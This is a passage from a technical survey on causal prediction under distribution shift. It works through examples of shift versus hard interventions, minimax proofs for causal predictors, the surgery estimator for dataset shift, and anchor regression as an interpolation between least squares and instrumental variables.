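At t = 1.8 the mean squared error is 17.96 for the causal coefficient, 8.98 for 5/3 and 6.24 for 2. The best b is now 2.62, farther from the causal value than 2 is, because more of the variation in X comes from H, and that variation changes Y by three units for each unit of X. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example where the causal predictor does worse than least squares at every size of shift in H. A hard intervention on H would not help, since H has no parents.

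### When the size of the shift is known

So far t has been unknown. Suppose X is the dose of a drug, H is the severity of the illness and Y is a score for side effects. A new hospital adds a known 3 units to whatever dose the doctor would have chosen, so a patient who receives 5 units would have received 2 under the old policy. An old dose of 2 goes with an average severity of 1, because H and εX contribute equally to the old dose. The expected score is therefore 7, with 5 from the dose and 2 from the severity. The causal predictor gives 5, which is too low, and the old coefficient of 2 gives 10, which is too high.

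In general, the best prediction is

t + 2(X − t).

Its error is H − εX + εY, which does not involve t, so its risk is 3 for any shift, the same as in undisturbed data. The known shift t has the causal coefficient, 1, because the hospital added it without regard to severity. The remainder X − t has the old coefficient, 2, because it is the dose the doctor would have chosen and still reflects severity. Applying the causal coefficient to all of X would give a risk of 5, and applying the old coefficient to all of X would give a risk of 3 + t².

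A hard intervention leaves no such remainder, so the best prediction is W, with a risk of 5.

The analyst does not have to find the causal coefficient separately if the training data contain recorded shifts. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* that, for a known constant shift, one can run least squares on both X and the shifting variable A, then insert the new value of A when predicting. In the coin-toss example, this regression gives 2X − A, and setting A to t gives 2X − t, the same prediction as above. The coefficients 2 and −1 sum to 1, the causal coefficient.

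This would not work if A never varied in training, because a model with no hidden confounder, Y = 2X plus noise of variance 3, produces the same joint distribution of undisturbed X and Y. Under that model, the right prediction after a shift is 2X, not 2X − t. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* likewise states that in the linear model with normal noise and a single covariate, data on the covariate and the outcome alone generally cannot identify the causal function.

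The effect of X on Y may also be curved. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) studies models of the form Y = f(X) + U and X = MZ + V, where Z is an outside variable that shifts X, and the hidden parts U and V may be related. Here V = X − MZ takes the role of X − t. Its relation to U stays the same when the distribution of Z changes, so someone who knows Z can predict Y with f(X) plus an estimate of U based on V. The paper adds that if Z is only a label, such as a hospital's name, using it as an extra covariate does not improve predictions for a hospital absent from the training data. The analyst cannot learn the size of the shift from a new name, but may be able to learn it from unlabelled data from that hospital.

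If the analyst believes the shift is u when it is really t, the corrected predictor's risk rises to 3 + (u − t)², which is still below the causal predictor's 5 if the error is smaller than 1.41. If the hospital announces an extra dose of 1.8 and then doesn't give it, the corrected predictor has a risk of 6.24, compared with 3 for the uncorrected predictor on the same patients. In a simulation by Oberst and colleagues, a predictor designed for one shift did better than its rivals when that shift occurred and worse when it didn't.

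Often the analyst knows the shift only roughly. If it has mean m and variance τ², the best linear prediction is

m + b(X − m), with b = 1 + 2/(τ² + 2),

and the risk is 5 − 4/(τ² + 2). With τ = 0 this is the known-shift prediction. With m = 0 it is the formula for an unknown shift. As τ² grows, the risk approaches that of the causal predictor, so what the old association is worth depends on how uncertain the analyst is about the shift, and not on how large the shift is.

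### A covariate that is an effect of the outcome

In many prediction problems the covariate does not cause the outcome at all. Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, mention medicine, where a patient's underlying condition often causes the measurements from which doctors infer it. Suppose Y is the severity of an infection and X is a marker in the blood, with

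X = Y + εX,

where Y and εX are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. Y has no causes among the covariates, so the causal predictor ignores X and always predicts 0. Its risk is 1. The best predictor in undisturbed data uses b = 1/2, which cuts the risk to 1/2.

If a new environment adds a random shift to X with second moment δ², the risk is

(1 − b)² + b²(1 + δ²),

and the best b is 1/(2 + δ²). A less precise blood analyser would produce a shift like this. After a hard intervention with second moment s², the risk is 1 + b²s². This might describe a treatment that brings the marker to a set level regardless of how severe the infection is. The table uses δ² = 2 and s² = 4, so that X has the same second moment in both new environments.

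| Coefficient | Risk with no change | Risk after the random shift | Risk after the hard intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1/2 (best with no change) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| b = 1/4 (best after the shift) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| b = 0 (causal) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The pattern is the same as before, even though the arrow between X and Y now points the other way and there is no hidden confounder. The shift makes the marker less reliable, so the best predictor halves the marker's coefficient but still uses it. The hard intervention makes the marker useless for prediction, so the best predictor drops it. The predictor with the old coefficient has the same error as the causal predictor exactly when the shift doubles the second moment of X from 2 to 4, in line with the rule for crossover points.

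Because a shift in X cannot affect Y here, the risk after the shift is the old risk plus δ²b², which penalises large coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recall that independent measurement errors in the covariates have the same effect, which is one justification for ridge regression, a standard method that penalises the sum of squared coefficients.

When the shift is a known constant, the predictor's slopes need no shrinking. Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, give an example with three covariates, all downstream of the outcome. The training environment adds 1 to the noise of each covariate, and the new environment subtracts 1. The best predictor in the new environment has the same slopes as in training, 2/5, 2/5 and 0, and only its constant changes, from −4/5 to 4/5. Using the non-causal association with this corrected constant gives a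 risk of 0.04, compared with 0.2 for the causal predictor, which ignores the covariates, and 2.6 for the training predictor with its old constant.

With several covariates, a shift in one also changes the best coefficients for the others. Suppose a second marker has the same relation to Y, with its own independent noise. In undisturbed data the best coefficients are 1/3 and 1/3. A random shift with second moment 2 in the first marker changes them to 1/7 and 3/7, and the risk rises only from 1/3 to 3/7. A hard intervention on the first marker changes them to 0 and 1/2, with a risk of 1/2. In both cases the second marker's coefficient moves away from its causal value of 0, so shrinking every coefficient towards its causal value by the same factor would be the wrong response to a shift.

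### How much depends on linearity and squared error

In any linear model, least squares gives the causal coefficients β plus a non-causal term, E[XXᵀ]^(-1) E[Xη], where η is everything else that enters Y. An independent shift that enters only at the covariates changes E[XXᵀ] but not E[Xη]. The non-causal term therefore changes but remains, and the analyst can calculate it from the old association and the size of the shift. If a hard intervention sets all the covariates independently of η, E[Xη] becomes zero and only β is left.

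The calculation for shifts assumes squared error and linear predictors. As Saengkyongam and colleagues note, only the first two moments of the shift affect the risk under these conditions. A constant shift of 1.8, a coin toss between 1.8 and −1.8, and a normal draw with variance 3.24 therefore all give the predictor bX the same risk. Under other measures of error, the three risks can differ. The choice of measure also affects which coefficient does better. In the running example, the coefficient 5/3 beats the causal one for constant shifts below 2 under squared error, but only for those below about 1.93 under average absolute error. The crossover points thus depend on the measure of error as well as the causal model.

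Allowing nonlinear predictors can matter much more. Suppose that in the running example a coin toss adds either 10 or −10 to X. The best linear predictor has b = 1.02 and a risk of 4.96, barely better than the causal one. But H + εX rarely exceeds 5 in absolute value, so the sign of X almost always reveals which shift the patient received. A predictor that uses 2X − 10 when X is positive and 2X + 10 when it is negative has a risk of about 3, because it uses information about H that a linear predictor cannot extract from X. If the shift were a normal draw with the same second moment, all the variables would be jointly normal, and no function of X could have a lower risk than the best linear predictor.

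The argument for hard interventions relies less on these assumptions. If Y = f(X) + η for some curved function f, and an intervention makes X independent of η, then f(X) has the smallest squared-error risk of all functions of X, whatever the distribution of η. But the analyst must know f at the values of X that the intervention produces, which may lie outside the range of the training data.

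## Hard and unbounded interventions: why the causal predictor transfers

In the running example, the causal predictor had a risk of 5 after every shift in X and every hard intervention on X. This follows from modularity, which means that the equation for Y and the distribution of its noise stay the same however an intervention alters the covariates' equations. Bühlmann traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognised in 1943 that an outcome's causes have a stable relation to it.

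### What stays the same when the covariates change

Suppose first that there is no hidden confounder. The outcome's equation is then

Y := f(X_pa, ε_Y),

where X_pa stands for the parents of Y and ε_Y is independent of them. Among patients whose parent variables have the value x, Y is distributed as f(x, ε_Y). That distribution depends only on f and on the distribution of ε_Y, so it is the same in every environment that leaves these two alone. Everything else may change, and hidden variables may act on the covariates as long as they do not also act on Y.

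Bühlmann calls this proof trivial, and the difficulty is in the assumptions. The environment must not act on Y directly or change how the covariates affect Y. Suppose a hospital starts to hold patients' blood pressure at a target, and its nurses check on them more often as a result. If the extra checks save lives in ways that don't depend on blood pressure, the protocol acts directly on the outcome as well as on the covariate.

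If there is a hidden confounder H, the result is weaker, because an intervention on X may change the distribution of Y given X, as the treatment example showed. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* notes that only the conditional distribution of Y given both X and H is sure to stay the same. However, the distribution of the causal predictor's residual is also stable. If Y = f(X) + η, the residual Y − f(X) is η. Interventions on the covariates may change how η relates to X, but not the distribution of η. The causal predictor's risk is therefore E[η²] in every such environment.

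### The minimax theorem

A minimax predictor has the smallest possible worst-case risk over a stated set of environments. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) starts from a set S of covariates for which the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in all training environments. It proves that, among continuous functions of all the covariates, E[Y | X_S] is minimax over all environments that share this conditional distribution, however different they are otherwise. Without hidden confounding, the parents of Y are such a set, and choosing them as S gives the causal predictor.

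The proof compares E[Y | X_S] with an arbitrary rival g, which may use all the covariates.

1. Take any environment Q in the collection. Construct a second environment P that keeps the joint distribution of X_S and Y, and keeps the distribution of the remaining covariates X_N, but makes X_N independent of X_S and Y. The distribution of Y given X_S has not changed, so P is in the collection too.
2. In P, the covariates X_N carry no information about Y. For any fixed value of X_N, the rival is just some function of X_S, and no function of X_S has a lower risk than E[Y | X_S]. The rival therefore does no better than E[Y | X_S] in P.
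3. E[Y | X_S] ignores X_N, so its risk in P equals its risk in Q.

So for every environment Q, there is some environment where the rival's risk is at least as high as the risk of E[Y | X_S] in Q. The rival's worst-case risk is therefore at least as high as that of E[Y | X_S].

This proof that the causal predictor is best only requires the collection to include environments where the non-parents are independent of Y. It does not require the "arbitrarily strong" interventions that textbook summaries often mention. When S is the set of parents, a randomised hard intervention produces P. It draws the parents jointly from their old distribution, draws the other covariates from theirs independently of the parents, and lets Y follow its own equation, so every covariate keeps its usual range.

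The theorem allows other predictors to tie with the causal one. For example, if the only possible intervention set X to zero for everyone, all linear predictors without a constant would do equally well. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) gives a short argument that the causal predictor is the unique optimum when the collection contains all hard interventions. Any other predictor must differ from the causal function at some point a. A hard intervention can set the covariates to a, and that predictor's risk then exceeds the causal predictor's by the square of the difference at a.

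Hidden confounding calls for a separate argument, because the distribution of Y given its observed parents may no longer be stable. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* shows that a single intervention is enough, provided it makes X independent of H. Under that intervention, the risk of a rival g is

E[η²] + E[(f(X) − g(X))²],

which is at least E[η²], the causal predictor's risk in every environment.

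This makes the result easy to apply but also shows a weakness of the worst-case criterion. If even one hospital on a buyer's list of possible hospitals assigns the dose at random, the causal predictor is minimax for the whole list, whether the list has two hospitals or a thousand.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average risks in a model where one covariate, Z = aY + noise, is an effect of the outcome Y, and the coefficient a varies between environments. If a averages zero, least squares on the pooled training data never has a lower average risk than the causal predictor, since any weight on Z adds error and on average removes none. If the average of a is not zero, the causal predictor has the lower average risk only when a varies enough. Suppose Y and the noise of Z have variance 1, and a averages 1. If a were always 1, the best weight on Z would be 1/2. Keeping this weight when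 a varies gives an average risk of 0.5 plus a quarter of the variance of a. The causal predictor ignores Z and has a risk of 1, so it does better than this only when the variance of a exceeds 2.

### Where unlimited strength enters

Noise interventions do not cut the arrow from H to X, so a set of only noise interventions may have no environment where X and η are independent. The causal predictor can still be minimax, but for a different reason.

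Take a linear model, and let a rival's coefficients differ from the causal ones by d. Its error is η − dᵀX, and its risk is

E[η²] − 2E[η dᵀX] + E[(dᵀX)²].

Write s² for E[η²] and q² for E[(dᵀX)²], the mean squared difference between the two predictions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[η dᵀX] is at most sq, so the rival's risk is at least

(q − s)².

The causal predictor's risk is s², so the rival can have a lower risk only while q is below 2s. If the shifts can grow without limit in every direction, q can too, whatever d is, and the rival's worst-case risk is infinite. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* states the condition as a requirement that the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ] be unbounded over the set of interventions. Under this condition, the causal predictor is the only minimax solution among linear predictors.

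The inequality also bounds how far a better predictor can be from the causal one. If a predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal predictor's, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most 4E[η²] in any environment. Strong hidden confounding thus leaves more room for improvement than weak confounding.

For the causal predictor to be minimax, shifts must be unlimited in every direction. Suppose two blood markers are both effects of an infection's severity, as in the earlier example, and that the first marker can shift by any amount but the second cannot shift. The minimax predictor gives the first marker a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1/2. The causal predictor ignores both markers, and its risk is twice as high.

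Realistic shifts are also limited in size. When shifts are small, the causal predictor loses accuracy, as the running example showed, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe it as unnecessarily conservative. A predictor that is minimax for shifts up to some limit can do better, but someone has to choose the limit. According to *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, a predictor that is minimax for one set of interventions has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal predictor's over any subset of that set. It can do worse than the causal predictor if the new environment lies outside the original set.

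### Which non-parents a predictor may also use

A change of environment seldom affects every covariate. To find which ones remain usable, one can add a node E for the environment to the graph, with an arrow to each variable it changes. A set of covariates gives stable predictions if E carries no further information about Y once their values are known.

We can read this from the graph using a rule called d-separation. Information flows along a path of arrows unless something blocks it. If the path runs straight through a variable, or the variable is a common cause of its two neighbours on the path, knowing the variable blocks the path. If two arrows meet head to head at a variable, the path is blocked unless we know that variable or one of its descendants.

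For example, let Y be the severity of an infection, and suppose that a new hospital uses a different analyser for one blood marker. The path E → marker ← Y has two arrows meeting at the marker, so conditioning on the marker opens the path. The predictor should therefore leave the marker out. The predictor can keep the patient's temperature, another effect of the infection, if the thermometers have not changed.

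If the new hospital is colder and room temperature affects the thermometer reading, the path is E → room temperature → reading ← Y. Using the reading alone would open this path, but adding room temperature to the predictor closes it again. The reading is therefore safe to use only together with room temperature, even though room temperature by itself doesn't help predict infection.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues describe the smallest set that is both stable and as predictive as possible, which contains all the parents of Y. Any descendants of Y in the set are direct effects of Y, and any ancestors of those effects in the set are their direct causes, like the room temperature. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for conditional means. When only certain covariates change, there is a set whose conditional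 mean for Y carries over to the new environment. Under further conditions this set is the largest possible, because the conditional mean of Y given any covariates that would add predictive information to the set does not carry over.

These results assume that the analyst knows which variables will change. Training data can show whether a set of variables gave stable predictions across the training environments but, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress, not whether it will do so in a new one. If every training hospital used the same kind of thermometer, the data could not show that a predictor relying on temperature might fail at a hospital with a different kind.

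### Selection diagrams and the surgery estimator

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use selection diagrams to show which mechanisms may differ between two populations. In these causal graphs, a square node points to each variable whose mechanism may differ. A variable without a square node pointing to it has the same equation and noise distribution in both populations.

They ask when researchers can carry the result of an experiment from one population to another. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the cities differ only in age, the researchers can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by New York's age distribution:

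P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here do(x) means that a hard intervention sets the treatment to x, z is age, and the asterisk marks New York. As an invented example, suppose the treatment raises survival by 2 percentage points in younger people and 10 in older people. If older people make up a quarter of the population in Los Angeles and half in New York, the average effect is 4 points in Los Angeles and 6 in New York.

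The formula can fail if z is a stand-in for age, such as language skill. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the language earlier, the average effect from Los Angeles applies without weighting. If the ages differ, weighting may be necessary. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from records of treatment, outcome and language skill, so they have to know where the difference arises. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if one can compute it uniquely from the experiment and from observations in both populations. They give rules for deriving the formula from the diagram.

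Transportability assumes that some data from the new population are available. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) uses the same diagrams to build a predictor before any such data exist. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so the diagram marks aspirin use with a square node.

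An ordinary predictor would use the association between aspirin and cancer, which arises because aspirin users are more likely to smoke and may not hold in other environments. Dropping aspirin from the predictor does not solve the problem, because conditioning on chest pain, a descendant of aspirin use, also opens the path from prescribing habits through smoking to cancer. The only stable set of covariates is the empty set.

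The surgery estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues predicts as if aspirin use had been set from outside. With T for cancer, C for chest pain and A for aspirin, it uses

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) P(C | T, A).

The formula keeps the base rate of cancer and the effects of cancer and aspirin on pain, and omits the prescribing habits. Suppose that 10% of patients have cancer, and that chest pain occurs in 80% of cancer patients who take no aspirin and 40% of those who do. For other patients, the figures are 10% and 5%. A patient without pain then has a 2.4% chance of cancer if they take no aspirin and a 6.6% chance if they do. Aspirin use still affects the prediction because it makes the absence of pain weaker evidence against cancer, but it no longer indicates whether the patient smokes.

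In a simulated linear version of the example, the surgery estimator's error stayed flat as the prescribing rule moved far from those in training, and it was lower than the error of a predictor with no covariates. Least squares did best near the training environments, but its error grew quickly farther away. The surgery estimator can also handle a change in the mechanism behind cancer, by relying on P(C | T, A) alone.

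Its algorithm tries every set of conditioning variables and checks whether the training data determine the resulting formula. It returns the formula that predicts best on held-out data, or reports failure if the data determine none. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the result is the best predictor that stays valid in all the environments without further assumptions, such as assumptions about the form of the equations or the size of the changes. They prove that it is minimax among all predictors only in special cases. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that when a certain graphical condition does not hold, using every stable covariate may not be minimax, and a subset may be more robust. This is possible because the minimax proof relied on an environment in which the unused covariates carry no information about Y, which interventions on only some variables may be unable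 to create.

The diagram's main limitation for choosing between noise and hard interventions is that a square node can stand for either. Pearl and Bareinboim add one whenever a variable's function or its noise distribution may differ, so a recalibrated sensor and a fixed dose look the same. In the running example, a square node at X would make the surgery algorithm fail, because H is hidden and the training data do not determine the effect of X. If an experiment supplied that effect, the result would be the causal predictor, with a risk of 5. But for a hospital that only added a known amount to each dose, a predictor could achieve a risk of 3.

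Correa and Bareinboim later extended transportability to soft interventions, such as a new rule that sets each dose according to the patient's condition. This lets researchers transfer the effects of more kinds of actions, but it does not by itself make the square nodes more specific about how two populations differ.

### Changes that involve the outcome or the hidden confounder

The causal predictor's guarantee covers only interventions on covariates. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues where a hidden confounder shifts, the causal predictor does worse than least squares, with or without adjustment for differences between training batches, even though it uses the exact causal coefficient. It also does worse than anchor regression, the method they propose.

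In the running example, a shift of t in H changes the prediction error by (3 − b)t. This change is 2t for the causal coefficient, b = 1, and zero for b = 3.

| Coefficient | Risk when H shifts by 0 | Risk when H shifts by 5 | Risk when X shifts by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 (causal) | 5 | 105 | 5 |
| b = 2 (best with no shift) | 3 | 28 | 28 |
| b = 3 | 5 | 5 | 105 |

The coefficient 3 protects against shifts in H exactly as the causal coefficient protects against shifts in X, even though it has no causal meaning. A buyer who expects new hospitals to differ mainly in the unrecorded severity of their patients' illness therefore has little reason to prefer the causal predictor. If both X and H can shift without limit, no linear predictor based on X has a finite worst-case risk.

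A shift of t in the noise of Y adds t² to the causal predictor's risk. If all the covariates are causes of Y, the shift adds the same amount to every other predictor's risk, because it doesn't affect the covariates. If some covariates are effects of Y, they change with Y, and a predictor that uses them can account for at least part of the shift.

The hidden confounder H can also cause large prediction errors when the intervention is on X alone. Suppose the intervention replaces the mechanism for X with X := kH. The new association between X and Y then depends on the scale of H, which the training data may not determine. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* constructs a class of models that agree on all the training data but differ in this scale. Any coefficient other than the causal one can have arbitrarily large error in some of these models. The causal coefficient avoids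 this, although it may be far from the best available.

Shifts do not have this problem, because H still enters X through the same term. The paper calls such interventions confounding-preserving. If the analyst knows the causal function, the training data determine what each of these interventions would do to the joint distribution of X and Y. The analyst can then work out the minimax predictor for a given set of these interventions. This predictor is generally not the causal one.

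### Covariates outside the training range

Strong interventions can give covariates values that never occurred in training. This isn't a problem in a linear model, because the same coefficients apply at every covariate value. In a nonlinear model, the causal function may still be minimax, but the training data determine it only within the range they cover.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* proves that, without assumptions about the causal function's form, no predictor is guaranteed to generalize to interventions that reach beyond the training range. If the function could be any continuous function, then for every predictor there is a model that fits the training distribution exactly but in which the predictor's worst-case risk exceeds the best possible by an arbitrarily large amount. This is true even if the predictor matches the causal function perfectly within the training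 range, because two continuous functions can agree there and diverge outside it. For example, data on doses of a drug up to 10 mg cannot show whether its effect keeps rising at 15 mg, levels off or turns harmful.

The predictor transfers again if we assume that the function is a weighted sum of known functions, such as a polynomial of fixed degree, or that it continues in a straight line beyond the training range. The paper's method, NILE, uses the straight-line assumption.

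A limit on the slope gives a weaker guarantee. Let K be the steepest slope possible and δ the greatest distance from the training range. Two functions that agree at the edge of the range can differ by at most 2δK. If all the interventions make X independent of H, the worst-case risk is therefore within 4δ²K² of the best possible. For doses up to 12 mg, with training data up to 10 mg and a slope of at most 3 points per mg, this bound is 144, the squared error of a prediction that is off by 12 points. The bound may be somewhat useful just beyond the training range, but it soon becomes too loose.

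Unlike unlimited shifts, hard interventions can make the causal predictor minimax while keeping every covariate within its usual range, where the causal function may be learnable from the data. For example, a protocol might assign ordinary doses at random. Unlimited shifts push covariates outside that range, so in a nonlinear model their guarantee depends on an assumption about values nobody has observed.

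The same difficulty can arise when an intervention acts on a cause of X. Suppose Y depends linearly on X, but an outside variable A, such as the outdoor temperature, moves X along an unknown curve. If a new environment sets A to a value outside its training range, there is no way to know how far X will move. The paper proves that, when there is hidden confounding, any predictor other than the causal one may then do arbitrarily badly. The causal predictor's risk remains E[η²] however far X moves.

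## Mean shifts: anchor regression and its limits

The causal predictor is minimax if the covariates can shift without limit, but new environments usually resemble the old ones somewhat. An analyst with data from ten hospitals can see how much they differ, and may assume that the next hospital will differ in similar ways, perhaps somewhat more. Anchor regression, proposed by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, relies on this assumption and minimises the worst-case risk over shifts in the directions seen in training, up to a size the analyst chooses.

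### The model and the objective

The method needs an anchor, an observed variable A from outside the system, such as a batch label or a hospital's name. The anchor may influence any variable in the system, but none of them may influence the anchor. The model is the linear one with an extra term:

Z = BZ + ε + MA.

Z again contains the covariates, the outcome and the hidden variables. The matrix M holds the direct effects of the anchor A on each of them. If A has one indicator variable per hospital, MA is a constant shift for each hospital. The anchor is uncorrelated with ε, and all variables have mean zero in the pooled data.

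For any coefficients b, one can split the residual Y − bᵀX into two parts. Write P_A for the linear regression of a variable on the anchor. Then P_A(Y − bᵀX) is the part of the residual that the anchor explains, which for hospital labels is the average residual in each hospital. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

E[(Y − bᵀX − P_A(Y − bᵀX))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − bᵀX))²].

The first term measures the scatter of the residuals within hospitals. The second measures how far each hospital's average residual is from zero, which shows how much the predictor is systematically too high in some hospitals and too low in others. The number γ sets the weight of these systematic errors. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error.

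In the coin-toss version of the running example, X = A + H + εX and Y = X + 2H + εY, where A is 1 or −1. The residual is

(1 − b)A + (1 − b)εX + (3 − b)H + εY,

and the anchor explains only the first term. The objective is therefore

γ(1 − b)² + (1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + 1,

with its minimum at b = 1 + 2/(γ + 2). This is the earlier formula for the best coefficient after a shift of size t, with γ in place of t².

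The analyst needs the anchor for training, but the trained predictor uses only X. The method therefore also works for new patients from hospitals that do not appear in the training data.

### Least squares on transformed data

Anchor regression needs no special software:

1. Regress each covariate and the outcome on the anchor. With hospital labels, the fitted values are the hospital means.
2. Multiply the fitted values by √γ and leave the deviations from them unchanged. The new covariates are X + (√γ − 1)P_A X, and the outcome changes in the same way.
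3. Run ordinary least squares on the transformed data.

Suppose γ is 4 and a hospital's average dose is 3 units above the overall mean. A patient there whose dose is 1 unit above the hospital's average is 4 units above the overall mean, and the transformed dose is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Least squares is then fitted to data in which the differences between hospitals are doubled, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificial interventional data.

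They warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from step 3 are not valid. When there are more covariates than observations, they keep the same three steps but replace least squares with the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to zero.

Small environments limit how much a large γ can achieve. Even if a predictor is right on average in a hospital, its average residual over a sample of n patients will not be exactly zero. The square of that average has an expected value of σ²/n, where σ² is the residual variance, so part of the penalty comes from sampling noise. Londschien shows that with n observations in every environment, the effective γ cannot exceed n. With ten patients per hospital, a γ of 100 has about the same effect as a γ of 9 with unlimited data.

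### Why the penalty equals a worst-case risk

Suppose that in a new environment a shift v takes the place of MA. The main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues states that, for every b, the anchor regression objective equals the largest risk E[(Y − bᵀX)²] over all shifts with

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.

The sign ⪯ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalues. The proof is short, and Londschien gives a version along these lines:

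1. Every variable is a fixed linear function of ε + MA, because Z = (I − B)^(-1)(ε + MA). The residual is therefore one too. Write it as rᵀ(ε + MA), where r depends on b and B but not on the environment. In the running example, the entries of r for H, X and Y are 3 − b, 1 − b and 1.
2. In training, ε is uncorrelated with the anchor, so the anchor explains exactly rᵀMA. The objective is then E[(rᵀε)²] + γ E[(rᵀMA)²].
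3. In the new environment the residual is rᵀ(ε + v). Since v is independent of ε and ε has mean zero, the cross term vanishes, and the risk is E[(rᵀε)²] + (rᵀv)².
4. Write K for γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ. If vvᵀ ⪯ K, then (rᵀv)² ≤ rᵀKr = γ E[(rᵀMA)²], so the risk never exceeds the objective. The shift v = Kr/√(rᵀKr) satisfies the condition and makes the two equal. (If rᵀKr is zero, the penalty is zero and no shift in the set affects the residual.)

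The analyst can estimate both parts of the objective from X, Y and A, without knowing B, M or the hidden variables. The variables do not have to be normally distributed. Londschien adds that the spread of the noise may differ between training environments as long as the noise is uncorrelated with the anchor. The guarantee then refers to the average noise over these environments.

The theorem also holds for random shifts, with E[vvᵀ] in place of vvᵀ, but step 3 fails if the shift is correlated with the noise, as it is for hard interventions. With γ = 5 in the running example, b is 9/7 and the theorem guarantees a risk of at most 4.43 for shifts in X up to √5. If a hospital sets X to zero for everyone, the shift is −H − εX. Its mean square is 2, below the limit of 5, but the risk is 5, above the bound of 4.43. Increasing γ would not help, because the risk is 5 for every b.

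In *Rejoinder*, a reply to comments on his paper about invariance, Bühlmann (2020) advises asking for which applications each kind of intervention is a reasonable approximation.

### Which shifts the guarantee covers

The matrix condition has a simple meaning. For every direction u, it requires

(uᵀv)² ≤ γ E[(uᵀMA)²].

The new shift may therefore be at most √γ times as large as the root-mean-square training shift in the same direction. Setting γ to 4 covers shifts up to twice that size, and setting it to 9 covers shifts up to three times that size.

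The shifts that satisfy the condition form an ellipsoid, and γ changes its size but not its shape. Suppose the analysers in different hospitals typically shift one blood marker by 3 units and another by 1 unit, and these shifts are uncorrelated. With γ = 4, the ellipsoid includes a shift of 6 units in the first marker alone or 2 units in the second alone, but not both at once.

If the second marker had always shifted by a third as much as the first, the set would contain only shifts in that proportion. It would exclude a shift in the second marker alone, however large γ is. The shifts of ten hospitals have at most nine independent directions because they average to zero, and more patients per hospital would not raise that limit.

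For the running example, the main cases are these:

| γ | Equivalent method | Coefficient | Shifts in X covered | Worst-case risk over these shifts | Risk with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Partialling out | 2 | none | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Least squares | 1.67 | up to 1 | 3.67 | 3.22 |
| 5 | none | 1.29 | up to 2.24 | 4.43 | 4.02 |
| ∞ | Instrumental variables | 1 | all | 5 | 5 |

### From partialling out to instrumental variables

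At γ = 0 the method ignores differences between hospitals and fits only the relation within hospitals, which statisticians call partialling out the anchor or adjusting for it. This gives the best linear predictor for an environment with no shift.

At γ = 1 the method is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. The theorem shows that least squares is already somewhat robust, since it is minimax for shifts up to the size of those in the training data. Values of γ between 0 and 1 cover only smaller shifts.

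As γ grows, the penalty forces the average residual towards zero at every value of the anchor. Instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects despite hidden confounders, has the same aim. An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only through the covariates and is unrelated to the hidden confounders. In the coin-toss example, A is an instrument. Changing A from −1 to 1 raises both X and Y by 2 on average, so the analyst can divide the change in Y by the change in X to get the causal coefficient, 1, without observing H.

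In finite samples, anchor regression coincides with the K-class estimators, which the econometrician Henri Theil introduced in 1958 to estimate causal coefficients, long before the robustness theorem. Rothenhäusler and colleagues credit Martin Emil Jakobsen with noticing this. Bühlmann notes that the standard instrumental variables estimator, two-stage least squares, can have a very large or even infinite variance. A large but finite γ reduces the variance considerably, though it usually adds a slight bias. Keeping γ finite instead of letting it go to infinity may therefore be sensible even for someone who only wants the causal effect.

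### Anchors that act on the outcome or on hidden variables

Analysts can seldom be sure that an anchor is an instrument. Hospitals, for example, may differ in how they dose a drug, but also in how ill their patients are and how good their nursing care is. The proof above holds even if the anchor is not an instrument, because M may have nonzero entries in any row. With one anchor, one covariate and one hidden variable, Rothenhäusler and colleagues count 512 possible graphs, and the theorem covers all of them as long as I − B is invertible.

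Suppose that in the running example the anchor acts on H instead of X:

H = A + εH
X = H + εX
Y = X + 2H + εY

The part of the residual that the anchor explains is now (3 − b)A, and the best coefficient is b = 3 − 2/(γ + 2). It starts at 2, as before, but approaches 3 as γ grows, moving away from the causal coefficient of 1. This is the right direction for prediction, because shifts in H do not affect the prediction error when b = 3. The analyst gets the appropriate protection without needing to know where the anchor acts.

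The analyst loses the causal interpretation. The same data on A, X and Y could come from a system in which A acts only on X, each unit of X raises Y by 3 units, and a hidden confounder pushes X and Y in opposite directions. The two systems react identically to a change in A, so the guarantee holds in both, but they react differently to a hard intervention on X. If X is a dose and a new protocol fixes it, a predictor with the coefficient 3 would give the correct effect of the dose in the second system but overstate it threefold in the first.

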